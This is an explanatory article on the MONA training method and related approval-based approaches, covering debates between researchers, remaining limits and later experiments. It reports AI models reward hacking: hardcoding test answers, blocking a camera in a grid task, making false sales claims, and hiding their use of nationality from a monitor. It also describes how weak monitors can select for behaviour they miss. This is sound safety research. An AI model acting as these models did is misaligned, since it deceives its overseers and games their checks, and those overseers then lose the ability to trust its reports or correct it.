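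Farquhar and colleagues think that step labels computed from rollouts are too far down this list, and that hindsight ratings based on simulated outcomes, such as those in RLHS, are too. They expect foresight ratings to be safer for future superhuman systems when combined with other methods that deal with single-step hacking. But the shop assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on foresight ratings learned to make false claims, so those other methods would have to work well.

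Filan pointed out to Lindner that the most dangerous rater is one with partial foresight, who correctly predicts a good result but not the bad way of getting there. For example, a program might propose setting up a company, and the rater might predict that it will make a profit without realising that the profit will come from wrongdoing. A rater who doesn't foresee that a hack will succeed has no reason to reward the step that prepares it, and one who understands the whole hack will disapprove. Lindner thought such partial foresight unlikely when a person imagines how a plan would unfold, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market, where traders gain by predicting the result whether or not they approve of it.

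Filan also raised Ngo's example of the novel. Lindner conceded that a manipulative policy could get the highest possible approval. He thought training was unlikely to find it, because the first steps toward such a policy usually look odd to people, so they get less approval than honest ones.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, it stopped the model from writing easy tests, but the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Making this unrewarding required a separate penalty of 0.002 points per character of code. At that rate, 200 extra characters took away 0.4 points, while passing every test earned only 1.

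Farquhar and colleagues argue that single steps are easier to supervise because they offer fewer ways to mislead the overseer, and they advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a very capable system, the steps may need to be very small, and nobody yet knows how small.

Training on approval also keeps a model from learning good steps that people can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Filan thinks the move is a poor example, because Lee Sedol took it seriously as soon as he saw it. Some opening moves introduced by Go programs are better examples, since a player may have to look ahead about ten moves to see why they work.

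Filan suggested training a Go program on approval from a model that judges positions about as well as a strong amateur, to see how far the program would surpass that model. Lindner liked the idea and expected that the program could become significantly superhuman, because people are much better at judging moves than at inventing them.

The existing experiments provide little evidence about this. The language models took only two steps per task, and the task with more steps was a toy problem. Farquhar and colleagues also told the programming model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned.

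The experiments also didn't compare MONA with letting the overseer choose each action. When a reader raised this, Farquhar's team replied that the models improved on the true objective during training, so they must have surpassed their starting point. This is good evidence that the learner surpassed the overseer in the loan task, where the overseer was the same model as the learner before training. But in the programming task, only the learner had been told to perform badly, so the overseer may have been better from the start.

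Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring and correcting hacks would be enough for those systems. They expect it to become useful when people can no longer detect some hacks. They warn that using a weak monitor's verdicts in ordinary training can select for the behaviour that the monitor misses.

### Later results

About three months after publishing the paper, the MONA team reported that in one run of the loan experiment they had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The results were almost the same, and the model still used nationality without mentioning it, so the monitor's penalty can't explain the concealment. The team suspects that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality in loan decisions, and that it therefore found another way to use the information.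 This makes the experiment weaker evidence that penalties teach models to hide things, but the comparison between ordinary training and MONA still holds.

The update also examined whether MONA had succeeded only because the learner never discovered the hack. In early versions of the programming task, the model rarely tried to cheat, and both training methods produced honest behaviour. So the team started a learner in the grid task with a policy that already blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. They had also tried a fourth task, an auction, but the results were inconclusive.

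The MONA paper notes that ordinary chatbot training is already close to MONA, because people rate one reply at a time. Sycophancy in chatbots therefore shows how much single-step reward hacking this kind of training can leave in place.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the data the team had released for the grid task and tried replacing the exact approval with a learned estimate. The first two rows of the table come from the released data, which Heath didn't reproduce by retraining. The last row is the best of Heath's own runs with learned approval.

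| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath trained one simple model to predict whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, then used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. The learner never hacked, but it mostly failed at the task, so it may not have been capable of hacking. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. With longer training, the learner might succeed at the task or start hacking.

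Even if this approach worked, it would need examples that someone had already labelled as hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise the hack. Exact approval for the grid came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. Heath's experiment therefore suggests that MONA still needs a source of approval that is accurate enough to teach the task but doesn't need the answer in advance.

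*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) looks for a version of Christiano's idea that doesn't rely on iterated amplification. It compares the idea to a person who takes pride in being honest and admires someone who values honesty. Deceiving the admired person might win their praise later, but the plan looks bad by the standards they hold now. In the same way, a program that evaluates its plans by the overseer's present standards would reject a plan to manipulate the overseer, even if the manipulated overseer would approve of it afterwards.

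The essay leaves two problems open. A program considers far too many plans for a person to rate them all, so it needs a learned model of the overseer's ratings, and its choices could go wrong wherever the model differs from the overseer. The model is also limited by what the overseer knows. When a program is designing new technology, the overseer can't judge a plan that depends on a concept they have never heard of.
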